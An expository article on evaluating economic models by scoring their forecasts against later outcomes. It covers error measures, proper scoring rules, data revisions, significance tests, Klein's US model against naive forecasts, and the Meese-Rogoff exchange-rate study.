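# Testing economic models by scoring their predictions against later outcomes

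## What it means to score an economic model

An economic model is a set of equations or rules that links some facts about an economy to others. It might link interest rates and last year's output to next year's growth, or fares and journey times to the number of people who take a train. Economists mostly judge a model by how closely it fits data they already have. A harder test is to record what the model predicts about a quantity nobody has yet observed, then measure how far the prediction was from the outcome. Economists were doing this by about 1950, when they compared Lawrence Klein's model of the US economy with naive forecasts, which need no theory. They have since done it for exchange rates, recessions, inflation, commuting, choices between gambles and the cost of leaving a trade bloc.

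Scoring a growth forecast requires deciding which of several published growth figures to compare it with and what would have counted as a good forecast. If the forecast was 2.2% and the chosen figure is 1.6%, the error is 0.6 points. Changing either decision can change the verdict on the forecast.

### From a model to a dated prediction

The modeller first uses past data to estimate the model's coefficients, which set how strongly one quantity moves with another, then enters values for the inputs and computes a prediction. The prediction needs an issue date, a target date and an exact definition of the quantity, because growth over one quarter at an annual rate differs from growth over a whole year. Once the outcome is known, the scorer uses a formula to turn the gap between prediction and outcome into a score. The scorer then applies the same formula to a benchmark, a forecast made without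 the theory under test, such as "same as last year". The model's average error means little without this comparison. If it is one percentage point and the benchmark's is half a point, the theory made the predictions worse.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a version of this with its Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. The forecasts come from people, whatever models they use, but they are scored the same way a model's would be. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, reports that the questionnaires go out after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's national accounts, and the panelists reply before the first revision a month later. Anyone scoring the forecasts therefore knows which figures the panelists had.

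A model's inputs make it harder to score. An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, so the forecaster has to predict every input too. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if named inputs, such as a tax rate or an oil price, take given values. Suppose a model puts inflation at 2% when the oil price is flat and adds 0.2 points for every 10% rise in oil. A forecaster expects flat oil and publishes 2%. Oil then rises by 50% and inflation is 3.1%. The published forecast was off by 1.1 points, but with the actual oil price the model gives 3.0%, so the wrong oil price accounts for all but 0.1 points of the error. If inflation had stayed at 2% despite the rise in oil, the published forecast would have been exactly right, but the model would have been off by a full point.

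For testing a theory the conditional error is usually the more relevant one, provided the modeller reruns the old equations and changes nothing but the inputs. (The term has a second meaning in statistics. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, use "conditional" for tests of whether one forecast is more accurate than another in a given state of the economy, such as a recession.)

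A close fit to the data used to estimate a model is weak evidence for the model, because the modeller chose the coefficients to make the errors on that data small. Modellers therefore often hold back the later part of the record. For example, they might estimate the model on 1960 to 1990, predict 1991, add 1991 to the data, predict 1992, and so on. Clark and McCracken note that holding back more years gives more forecasts to score but leaves fewer years for estimating the coefficients.

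Economists call forecasts of held-back years pseudo-out-of-sample, because the modeller lived through those years and may have picked the model knowing how they turned out. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, doubts that testing a model this way offers much protection against overfitting. The dispute matters a good deal for exchange rate models. Predictions published before the event avoid this problem, since nobody can tune a model to an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

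*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) shows how much a score can depend on which version of the data is used. The US Commerce Department used to publish an index of leading indicators, which was meant to fall before the economy did. In the September 1974 version, the index was still rising steadily ten months after a recession had begun. The department later rebuilt the index, and the December 1989 version clearly signals the same recession. A researcher who scored the 1989 version would credit the index with a warning that nobody could have got from it at the time.

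Correcting a real bias in past forecasts can fail to improve later ones. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) tried three ways of correcting survey forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP, which had a clear bias in the fitted data. The corrections mostly did little for forecasts outside the sample because the bias kept changing.

### Which figure counts as the outcome

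Statistical agencies revise GDP for a given quarter many times as new source data come in. Every few years they also change a definition or a base year and recalculate the history. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage. Croushore follows US output growth in the first quarter of 1977 through 108 vintages. The first release, in May 1977, showed growth of 5.2% at an annual rate. The figure was as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in those of the early 2000s. A 5% forecast would have missed by 0.2 points against the first release, 4.6 points against the highest figure, and 0.1 points against the early-2000s figure.

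Data revisions also affect averages over longer periods. Between the 1995 and 2001 vintages of the data, average growth over some five-year periods changed by as much as 0.6 percentage points, partly because the government had changed how it weights prices.

How much does this matter for a track record? The usual score for numerical forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE). Square each error, average the squares, and take the square root:

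RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

where each e is an outcome minus its forecast. The result is in the same units as the forecast, and the squaring makes one error of 4 points count as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. Stark computed it for the Philadelphia panel's forecasts of real GDP growth from 1985 to 2007, using five versions of the outcome. For the quarter in progress, the panel's RMSE was 1.40 points on the initial releases. It was 1.68 on figures published a quarter later, 1.84 and 1.87 on those published five and nine quarters later, and 1.92 on the data as they stood when Stark did the sums. These are the same forecasts, with an error more than a third larger. For inflation the choice hardly mattered, and the RMSE stayed between 0.83 and 0.86.

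Data revisions affect comparisons between forecasts less than they affect absolute scores. The panel's RMSE for GDP growth was about 20 to 30% below that of a no-change forecast, and revisions did little to change that ranking. However, *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* reports that standard accuracy measures can depend on the data vintage when the record covers only five years of quarters.

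No version of the outcome data suits every purpose. The first release is close to what most forecasters were trying to predict. Later figures are probably closer to what the economy did, but they include changes of definition that no forecaster in 1985 could have anticipated. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* lists all five versions beside the forecasts, so users can calculate forecast errors against whichever they prefer. It is best to choose a version before seeing which gives the best score.

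### Scores for probabilities

Many predictions are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a recession within a year. A single outcome cannot show whether such a forecast was right or wrong, so these forecasts have to be judged over many outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25.

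The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how their employer would grade them might work out which forecast would score well instead of working out the weather. The squared gap removes the temptation. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one that the forecaster states. Then

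expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating p, the probability they believe. If the score used the absolute gap instead of the squared one, the forecaster could improve their expected score by exaggerating. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70% and a lower, better score of 0.30 by stating 100%.

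*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

Brier's own example has ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. Brier's own figures are twice as large because he added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain". A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% each time, which would have scored 0.21. That constant forecast is the base rate, the usual benchmark for probabilities. Nobody knows the frequency of rain in advance, so a fair benchmark uses the past frequency. If that had been 20%, the constant forecast would have scored 0.22. Brier attributed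 some of the early criticism from Weather Bureau forecasters to their disillusionment at finding how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

The base-rate forecast also shows why calibration is not enough. Calibration means that stated values agree with realised ones, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be sharp as well, meaning as concentrated as they can be while staying calibrated.

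Comparing scores across different sets of events can be misleading, especially when the events are rare, because some things are easier to predict than others. If the economy is in recession one quarter in ten, forecasting a 10% chance every quarter earns a Brier score of 0.09. Lower scores are better, so a model that scores 0.10 has done worse than the base rate. On evenly matched elections, a score of 0.20 is respectable, since forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Meteorologists use skill scores, which rescale the result so that 0 means no better than the benchmark and 1 means perfect. Brier's rain forecaster gets about 0.55 on this scale. Skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. For the Brier score, the gain from doing this shrinks as the number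 of independent forecasts grows.

### Four quarters of growth

A good score can mean little, as this invented example shows. The benchmark predicts that each quarter's growth will equal the previous quarter's, and growth was 2.2% in the quarter before the example begins.

| Quarter | Growth | Model | Same as last time | Model's squared error | Benchmark's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
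| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.56 | 11.56 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.36 | 6.76 | 6.40 |
| Mean | | | | 0.78 | 4.63 | 3.85 |

The model's RMSE is √0.78, or 0.88, and the benchmark's is √4.63, or 2.15. The two forecasts are equally accurate in the first two quarters, so the whole gap comes from the last two.

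Could luck account for it? In any sample one of two forecasts has to come out ahead, as Diebold points out, even if they would do equally well in the long run. Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised a test for this in 1991 and published it in 1995. The Diebold-Mariano statistic starts from the difference in loss in each period (here, the last column of the table) and compares its average with zero:

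DM = mean difference / standard error of the mean difference

The mean is 3.85. The four differences have a standard deviation of 4.57, which gives a standard error of 4.57/√4, or 2.29, and a ratio of about 1.7. In a long series, economists would want a ratio of about 2 before calling the difference real. With four observations the bar is higher still. Even on the generous assumption that the differences follow a bell curve, a ratio this far from zero would turn up about one time in five if the two forecasts were equally good. (The original formula divides by n where the calculation above divides by n − 1, and gives 1.95. A small-sample correction that Clark and McCracken recommend brings it back to 1.68.)

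The test assumes only that the loss difference has a stable mean, a finite variance and a stable pattern of correlation over time. It assumes nothing about where the forecasts came from, so it works for surveys and market prices as well as for equations. Nobody could check the assumption about the loss difference with only four quarters of data, one of them from a slump.

The example is weaker than even the ratio suggests, because one slump caused both of the benchmark's large errors. The benchmark, "same as last time", was 2.4 for the quarter in which growth fell to −1.0, then −1.0 for the quarter in which growth recovered. The evidence is weaker still against a constant forecast of 2.0, which has an RMSE of 1.53, well below the original benchmark's. The model ties with the constant forecast in one quarter, does slightly worse in two and beats it only in the slump, and the ratio becomes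 0.95.

The Philadelphia panel's easy win over no-change forecasts of GDP growth should also be discounted, because one quarter's growth is a poor guide to the next. Stark also compared the panel with autoregressions, simple equations that use past data to estimate how much weight to give recent growth. Beyond the quarter in progress, the panel's forecasts were hard to distinguish from these in accuracy.

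The number of independent outcomes that a set of forecasts amounts to is its effective sample size. It is often far below the number of forecasts. Someone who issues a year-ahead forecast every quarter for ten years has forty of them, but each one shares three of its four quarters with the next. A rough formula is

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations between errors 1, 2, 3 … periods apart)

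If each year-ahead error is the sum of four independent quarterly surprises of similar size, those correlations are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the denominator is 4, and forty forecasts are equivalent to ten independent ones. Correlation across places also reduces the number of independent tests. Forecasts of 2009 growth for twenty countries provide far fewer than twenty, because one financial crisis caused most of the errors.

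Statistical corrections for overlap exist, but they need many forecasts to work well. Clark and McCracken simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and applied a common version of the test for a difference in accuracy, set to find a spurious difference 10% of the time. With forecasts made eight periods ahead, it found one 27% of the time when there were twenty forecasts and 14% of the time when there were eighty. The test is thus most likely to favor one of two equally accurate models when the record is short and the forecasts are long-range.

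### Prediction and accommodation

The best-known argument for scoring economic models comes from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts things not yet observed, rather than by how realistic its assumptions are. Every useful theory leaves out most of the world, so its assumptions are false if taken literally. Friedman thought only a theory's predictions could show whether its assumptions were close enough for the purpose at hand. For example, he described a tree whose leaves grow as if each were deliberately seeking the most sunlight. Leaves don't deliberate, but the hypothesis still predicts where they will be dense. Friedman also counted predictions about past events, provided the person making the prediction does not know how they turned out. Many pseudo-out-of-sample exercises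 fail this condition.

Accommodation, which means adjusting a model to fit an outcome already known, may be too easy to be a good test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name predictivism for the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Northcott, in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, argues for prediction using the example of a rise in the dollar. Afterwards, one can explain the rise by interest rate expectations, good manufacturing data, trouble abroad or traders taking profits, and each explanation fits. Evidence E favours hypothesis H over a rival H* to the extent that the ratio p(E|H) / p(E|H*) exceeds 1, and if every explanation implies that the dollar rose, the ratio is 1. Few people will have predicted the rise, so a correct forecast separates the hypotheses better. Northcott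 accepts that fitting the past is enough when no plausible rival exists, as with monetary expansion and the German hyperinflation of 1923, or when a controlled experiment has already ruled the rivals out. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, also report considerable disagreement among philosophers over how much a successful novel prediction is worth. But Northcott's argument seems right for most of economics, where rivals are plentiful and experiments scarce.

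### What to ask of a track record

The first step is to count the independent outcomes in the record. A record of forty overlapping forecasts that spans one expansion and one slump may contain little more than two.

How to interpret a score also depends on whether the benchmark had the same information as the forecaster. The Philadelphia panel's RMSE for unemployment was roughly 25 to 40% lower than those of the simple benchmarks. Much of that lead disappeared when Stark gave a benchmark the latest monthly unemployment figures, which the panelists had already seen. That part of the lead came from newer data, not from a better understanding of the labour market.

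It also matters which inputs the forecaster knew and which were guesses, as the oil example shows. If the forecast was about the effect of a policy, scoring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. For example, a forecast that a tax cut will add 1% to output means 1% more than output would have been without the cut, which nobody can observe. The forecast could be right whether output then rises by 3% or falls by 2%. Estimating what output would have been without the cut requires further assumptions.

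## Klein's model of the US economy against naive forecasts

Lawrence Klein built Model III, a model of the whole US economy, in the 1940s and fitted it to annual data from 1921 to 1941. One equation relates consumer spending to income and a time trend, and another relates business investment to firms' recent receipts and the capital they already own. Others cover inventories, wages, house building, rents, bank deposits and interest rates. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, introduces it as a sixteen-equation model but works with fifteen because he reclassifies total rents as an input. Klein estimated the coefficients of twelve equations from data. The other three are accounting identities, which are true by definition.

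Consumption depends on income, but income includes what people earn by making consumer goods, so neither can be calculated before the other. The modeller takes fourteen inputs from outside the model, such as government spending and construction costs, along with the previous year's figures, and solves for all fifteen unknowns together.

Andrew Marshall tested Klein's equations on 1946 and 1947, two years that Klein had not used to fit them. Marshall entered the actual figures into each equation and measured the gap between its two sides. The output equation was too high by $61 billion in 1946 and $38 billion in 1947, in 1934 dollars, when private output was about $95 billion and $87 billion. The consumption equation was too low by about 15% in both years. Marshall rejected these two equations and a third, for savings deposits. In all three, the gaps were at least five times the largest in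 the interwar data. Two more equations looked doubtful.

Carl Christ of the Cowles Commission, a Chicago research group that specialised in models of this kind, revised the equations that had failed. After the war, households and firms held about twice as much money, adjusted for prices, as in any year from 1921 to 1939, so he added money holdings to the consumption equation. He replaced the failed output equation with one for how much a given amount of labour can produce, added an equation for wages, and dropped three equations that nothing else in the model depended on. The revised model had ten estimated equations and four identities. Christ fitted it to the interwar years plus 1946 and 1947, leaving out the war years because of government controls, and tested it on 1948.

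### Two checks on 1948

The first check compares each equation's error in 1948 with its errors in the years used to fit it. Christ entered the true 1948 figures, took the gap e between the two sides of the equation, and passed the equation if

−ks ≤ e ≤ ks

where s is the equation's estimated typical error and k is a multiplier slightly above 3. Christ set k so that, if the equation still held, there was a 99% chance that the interval covered at least 95% of its errors.

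Nine of the ten equations passed. The repaired consumption equation failed because its error of $6.9 billion exceeded the limit of $6.4 billion.

Christ acknowledged that an equation could pass the test because it was poor to begin with and had not become worse. One version of the labour equation put the 1948 wage bill at $24 billion when it was $115 billion. It still passed, because it had fitted the earlier years so badly that its error limit was about $250 billion. Christ's second version of the equation did much better.

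The second check requires forecasts. Christ made them with what economists call the reduced form, a set of equations in which each unknown depends only on the inputs and on earlier years' values. The inputs were the true ones for 1948, so these were conditional forecasts. Christ compared them with two rules that Marshall had called naive models:

Naive model I: next year's value = this year's value

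Naive model II: next year's value = this year's value + (this year's value − last year's value)

Consumption, for example, was $86.5 billion in 1946 and $81.7 billion in 1947. The first rule, which repeats the previous year's value, gives $81.7 billion for 1948. The second, which repeats the fall of $4.8 billion, gives $76.9 billion. The model's forecast was $80.2 billion, and the actual figure was $82.8 billion. Christ compared the model's errors directly with the naive ones, a stricter test than Marshall's, which in effect rejected an equation only if its errors were about three times as large as the naive ones.

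The table gives the errors for all thirteen variables. Each error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Variable | Outcome, 1948 | Model's error | Naive I error | Naive II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output ($bn, 1934 prices) | 90.3 | 17.8 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Disposable income ($bn, 1934 prices) | 79.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Consumption ($bn, 1934 prices) | 82.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
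| Net investment ($bn, 1934 prices) | 1.89 | 0.89 | −0.38 | −1.33 |
| Inventories ($bn, 1934 prices) | 34.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Private employment (millions) | 52.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| Private wage bill ($bn, current prices) | 114.7 | 7.1 | 10.0 | −3.2 |
| Yearly wage ($ thousand, current prices) | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Price level (1934 = 1) | 2.03 | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.16 |
| Building of owner-occupied homes ($bn, 1934 prices) | 1.86 | −0.18 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
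| Building of rental homes ($bn, 1934 prices) | 1.44 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Rent index (1934 = 1) | 1.24 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Corporate bond yield (%) | 3.08 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Each naive rule beat the model on seven of the thirteen variables. The model's worst error was on output, which it predicted would fall by 17%, from $87.3 billion to $72.5 billion, but which rose to $90.3 billion. The model also got the direction of change wrong for income, consumption, employment, inventories and the bond yield.

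Counting wins gives a near tie on prices the same weight as a $15 billion difference on output. Dividing each error by the variable's average yearly change puts the errors on one scale. On that scale, the model's errors average about 1.7, against 1.2 for the first naive rule and 1.3 for the second. Christ also estimated the forecasting equations by a method that used more of the model's economic theory, and the forecasts got worse.

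### Friedman's comment and Klein's reply

In a comment printed with Christ's paper, Milton Friedman discussed why it matters that a model lost to a forecast of "same as last year". An error in dollars means little on its own, and converting it to a percentage doesn't help. Someone who knows income and overestimates saving by 20% will underestimate consumption, which is about ten times as large, by only 2%, though both percentages describe the same mistake.

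Friedman therefore wanted naive models as the zero point of the scale, not as serious forecasting methods. The first rule is in effect a theory that nothing makes the economy change from one year to the next, so a model that cannot beat it has captured none of the forces behind such changes. Once a model has beaten the first rule, comparing it with the second, which extends the latest trend, can show whether the model captures anything beyond that trend.

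Christ had suggested that the model might still be worth keeping because it could predict the effects of a new policy, which a naive rule could not. Friedman replied that a naive rule can do this too, by predicting that the policy will have no effect. The model's estimates of policy effects came from the same year-to-year changes that it had just failed to predict, so Friedman saw no reason to trust them without separate evidence. He seems right that the model's defenders had to supply that evidence, but his argument doesn't show that the estimates were wrong. A model could estimate the effect of government spending correctly and still forecast 1948 badly because its consumption equation was wrong.

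In his reply, Klein first questioned Christ's data, which showed real output falling by roughly 10% between 1946 and 1947 while employment rose by 2.5 million and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein thought this was an obvious error, probably because official price indexes had understated prices under wartime controls. Christ agreed that something was wrong. A rough correction cut the new output equation's 1948 error from $8.9 billion to $3.4 billion, but Christ found no evidence that it would improve the model's forecasts of the important variables.

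Klein also objected that Christ had estimated the forecasting equations separately instead of solving the model. Klein solved a cut-down version with six estimated equations, taking the 1948 price level as known. This version beat each naive rule on four of six variables, but it forecast income of $68 billion, which was $12 billion too low, and its consumption forecast was about $10 billion too low.

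Klein's earlier forecasts are better evidence for the model. Klein forecast real net national product of $121.6 billion for 1946, and the outcome in Christ's series was $115.2 billion. The naive rules, applied to the same series, give $135.4 billion and $129.1 billion. For the 1947 fiscal year Klein forecast $104.5 billion, and the figure for the calendar year was $103.3 billion. The naive rules give $115.2 billion and $95.0 billion. Klein beat both rules in both years, despite having to guess the inputs. The result is weaker because Klein supplied the price level from outside the model, and also believed that the 1947 outcome in Christ's data was wrong and that the forecast had really been too low.

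Klein and Christ also disagreed about what they were testing. Klein held that a competent forecaster would have adjusted the equations using recent errors and surveys of households and firms. Christ wanted a procedure that others could repeat with the same result, which meant leaving out judgment. His test is therefore weak evidence of how well Klein could forecast with the model.

### What one year can show

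Friedman and Klein both warned against drawing much from a single year. The model wrongly predicted a slump and, as one would expect from that mistake, its forecasts of output, income, consumption, employment and inventories were all too low. Because these errors are related, the effective sample size for the thirteen variables is much closer to one than to thirteen.

Even the count of wins was partly arbitrary. Three of the thirteen variables follow from the others by definition, and Klein argued that a model with ten estimated equations should be scored on only ten predictions. Christ showed that the model's score against the first naive rule could range from three out of ten to six out of ten, depending on which three variables one leaves out. He also pointed out that adding new variables defined in terms of the old ones could raise the score to 93 out of 100.

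Refitting the consumption equation after it failed was partly learning and partly accommodation. Christ added money holdings after seeing that Klein's version had failed in 1946 and 1947, so a better fit to those years was no evidence for the change. On the new data for 1948, Klein's equation would have been off by about $12 billion and the revised one was off by $6.9 billion, so the revision had captured something real, though the equation still failed the test. Christ then tried replacing money holdings with the previous year's consumption, which cut the error to $3.6 billion. Klein had suggested using past consumption at the start, but Christ tried it only after the 1948 failure, so the smaller error is weak evidence until someone tests the equation on 1949.

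Geoffrey Moore of the National Bureau of Economic Research drew a less favourable conclusion. The revised equations did much better than Klein's, but he thought the models must rest on a weak foundation if two more years of data and a few new terms could make so much difference.

### The Klein-Goldberger model and the "statistical illusion"

Klein's next major model, built with Arthur Goldberger, was soon tested in the same way. Koopmans (1956), in *The Klein-Goldberger Forecasts for 1951, 1952 and 1954*, set its published forecasts for those three years against naive ones. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, summarises the other early tests, which had mixed results. Christ found that naive models did better than the first two versions. Daniel Suits found that a later version did better than the same naive models. Jon Cunnyngham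 then compared the model with autoregressions, which are harder to beat than a forecast of "same as last year", and found that the autoregressions did better.

In 1957 Friedman and Gary Becker argued that economists had been scoring such models on the wrong variable. Pinzón-Fuchs (2023), in *Friedman, Becker, and Klein on statistical illusions*, sets out their argument, which uses a model with two equations:

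C = a + bY + u

Y = C + I

C is consumption, Y is income, I is investment and u is the part of consumption that the first equation misses. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (a + I + u) / (1 − b)

If someone tells the forecaster what income will be, the error in predicting consumption is u. But if the forecaster has to predict income too, the error is u/(1 − b), which is ten times as large when b is 0.9.

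Suppose a = 10, b = 0.9 and investment is 10. The model predicts income of 200. If consumers spend 2 more than the equation implies, the extra spending becomes other people's income, some of which they spend in turn, and income rises to 220. Consumption is then 210, while the equation would have predicted 208 given the true income, an error of about 1%. The model's income prediction is off by 20, or about 9%. Friedman and Becker called it a statistical illusion to conclude from the first error that the model works. They compared six consumption functions on historical data. The two Keynesian ones, in which consumption depends on current income, had the second and third smallest errors when income was known, but their forecasts of income were poor.

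Klein answered in 1958 that the proper test was to compare forecasts with outcomes in years not used to fit the model. He also defended the models as useful for evaluating policy and tracking the economy's ups and downs. Pinzón-Fuchs credits Friedman and Becker with anticipating the method that modellers later adopted, which was to simulate the whole model instead of checking its equations one at a time. The calculations were still very laborious at the time. Simulating the whole model is compatible with Klein's test, since a forecaster can still score the results on new years.

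### Making the comparison fair

By the late 1960s there were several quarterly models, but their published records were hard to compare because their builders had used different data, forecast different periods, and taken different variables as given. As Cooper points out, a model that takes net exports as an input has an unfair advantage in forecasting GNP over one that has to predict them.

Cooper repeated Christ's test on a larger scale, estimating seven models on one set of data and having them forecast the same period. Cooper reported which inputs each model took as known and used their true values. Like Christ, and for the same reason, Cooper allowed no adjustments based on the forecaster's judgment. As a minimum standard, the models had to beat a mechanical forecasting scheme.

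The published forecasts that businesses and governments used did include judgment, and by the 1980s they had a fairly good record. Christ (1993), in *Assessing Applied Econometric Results*, reviews Stephen McNees's studies of forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. The forecasts' errors were usually smaller than those of a mechanical method that used only each variable's own past. A mechanical method that used several variables together did slightly better than the forecasters on real GNP and slightly worse on most other variables. The forecasters' adjustments usually helped but tended to be too large. Christ recalls Paul Samuelson's caricature of the process as a black box with only Lawrence Klein inside. Because judgment was mixed in, it is hard to say how much of the forecasts' accuracy came from the equations.

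### How long a model lasts

Christ preferred to judge models by conditional forecasts without adjustments. Eight US models scored this way had root mean squared errors of about 0.7% for GNP one quarter ahead and 2.5% to 4.5% eight quarters ahead. Even a correct model's errors normally grow somewhat, because new shocks arrive every quarter. If the shocks are independent, equally large and add up, the typical error after eight quarters is √8, or about 2.8, times the error after one. For the eight models, it was roughly 3.6 to 6.4 times. Christ thought this cast some doubt on the models but was not conclusive, because a correct model's errors can grow faster if it has longer lags or correlated shocks.

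Christ at first believed that there was a true model of the economy that economists could eventually find. By 1993 he had concluded that any model only approximates a changing economy, and that it typically stops fitting well when extended more than a year or two beyond the data used to build it. For example, most models built before the 1973 oil crisis had no variables for the price or quantity of oil, and most made large errors afterwards. Later models fitted the 1970s better, but their builders already knew about the crisis.

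Some simple relationships lasted much longer. In 1954 Henry Latané published an equation for the US money supply as a share of GNP, fitted to 1919–52:

M1/GNP = 0.100 + 0.795/r

where M1 is cash plus checking deposits and r is a long-term interest rate in percent. When Christ fitted the same form to 1959–91, the coefficients were 0.085 and 0.774. The equation is far from perfect, since its errors run in long waves, which suggests that it leaves something out. Christ nevertheless thought it a better bet for the future than more elaborate versions, which fitted the past more closely but had coefficients that kept shifting.

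Christ had also become more careful about policy. In 1951 he suggested that a model might be most useful when its inputs changed by unusually large amounts. The 1993 paper advises caution in using econometric results to predict the effects of any large, unprecedented policy change.

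## Exchange rate models against the random walk

The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and economists soon had several models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade. The models fitted the data of the 1970s reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three of them against a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable. The best forecast of a random walk is its current value, so the benchmark was the no-change rule that Christ had used against Klein's model. This rule forecast exchange rates more accurately than the models in almost every comparison.

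### Three models of the dollar

Neely and Sarno (2002), in *How Well Do Monetary Fundamentals Forecast Exchange Rates?*, explain the idea behind these models. An exchange rate is the price of one money in terms of another, so it should depend on the supply of each money and the demand for it. If the US money supply grows faster than Germany's, the dollar should fall against the mark. If US income grows faster, people need more dollars to pay for things, and the dollar should rise. All three models are versions of one equation:

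s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅T + a₆T* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, T is the accumulated trade balance and u is the error term. Stars mark the foreign country's values.

The Frenkel-Bilson model uses only money, income and short-term interest rates. It assumes that goods prices adjust at once, so the same goods always cost the same in both countries. The Dornbusch-Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. In this model, a cut in the money supply raises interest rates, which attracts foreign capital and pushes the currency above its long-run value. The currency then drifts back down as prices fall. The Hooper-Morton model adds both countries' trade balances.

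Meese and Rogoff first estimated each model on data through November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the data for December, re-estimated the coefficients and made new forecasts, repeating this each month through June 1981. They did this for the dollar against the mark, the yen and the pound, and for a trade-weighted average of the dollar's exchange rates.

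The table gives RMSEs, which are roughly in percent because the models forecast logarithms. It covers a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced money supplies and incomes with price levels, because money demand equations had recently become unreliable, especially in the United States. The versions with money supplies did not beat the random walk at any horizon either.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
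|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| | 6 | 8.71 | 9.78 | 11.28 | 10.51 |
| | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 6 | 11.58 | 12.55 | 13.86 | 12.69 |
| | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| | 6 | 6.45 | 7.83 | 8.64 | 8.92 |
| | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
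| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| | 6 | 6.09 | 6.63 | 6.33 | 6.80 |
| | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk is more accurate than the models in 35 of the 36 comparisons and ties in the other. For the mark a year ahead, the models' errors are 17% to 35% larger than the random walk's. Even so, the random walk forecasts poorly in absolute terms, missing the yen by about 18% over a year.

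Meese and Rogoff also tried other estimation methods, other measures of money and expected inflation, and other start and end dates. A few variants beat the random walk. With the past year's inflation as the measure of expected inflation, the Hooper-Morton model's error for the trade-weighted dollar a year ahead was about 2 percentage points lower than the random walk's. At the same horizon, the Dornbusch-Frankel model had an error of 16.0% for the yen against the mark, compared with 19.4% for the random walk, but it did worse than the random walk for the pound against either currency. With so many variants, a few would be expected to beat the random walk by luck.

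### Why the result was so damaging

Meese and Rogoff made these forecasts conditional by giving the models the actual later values of money, income, interest rates and the other inputs. Without those values, a defender of the models could have said that the theory was right and only the inputs were hard to predict. The random walk used none of this information and still forecast exchange rates more accurately.

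The result also undermined the earlier evidence for the models, which came from how well they fitted past data. Neely and Sarno call the result a "devastating critique". The models might have failed because there were too few data to pin down their coefficients. Meese and Rogoff tested this possibility in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), using ranges of plausible coefficients from theory and earlier studies. No combination beat the random walk at horizons under a year. The models did appear to do better at horizons beyond two years over a wide range of coefficients, as Rogoff later pointed out, but few people paid attention to this at the time.

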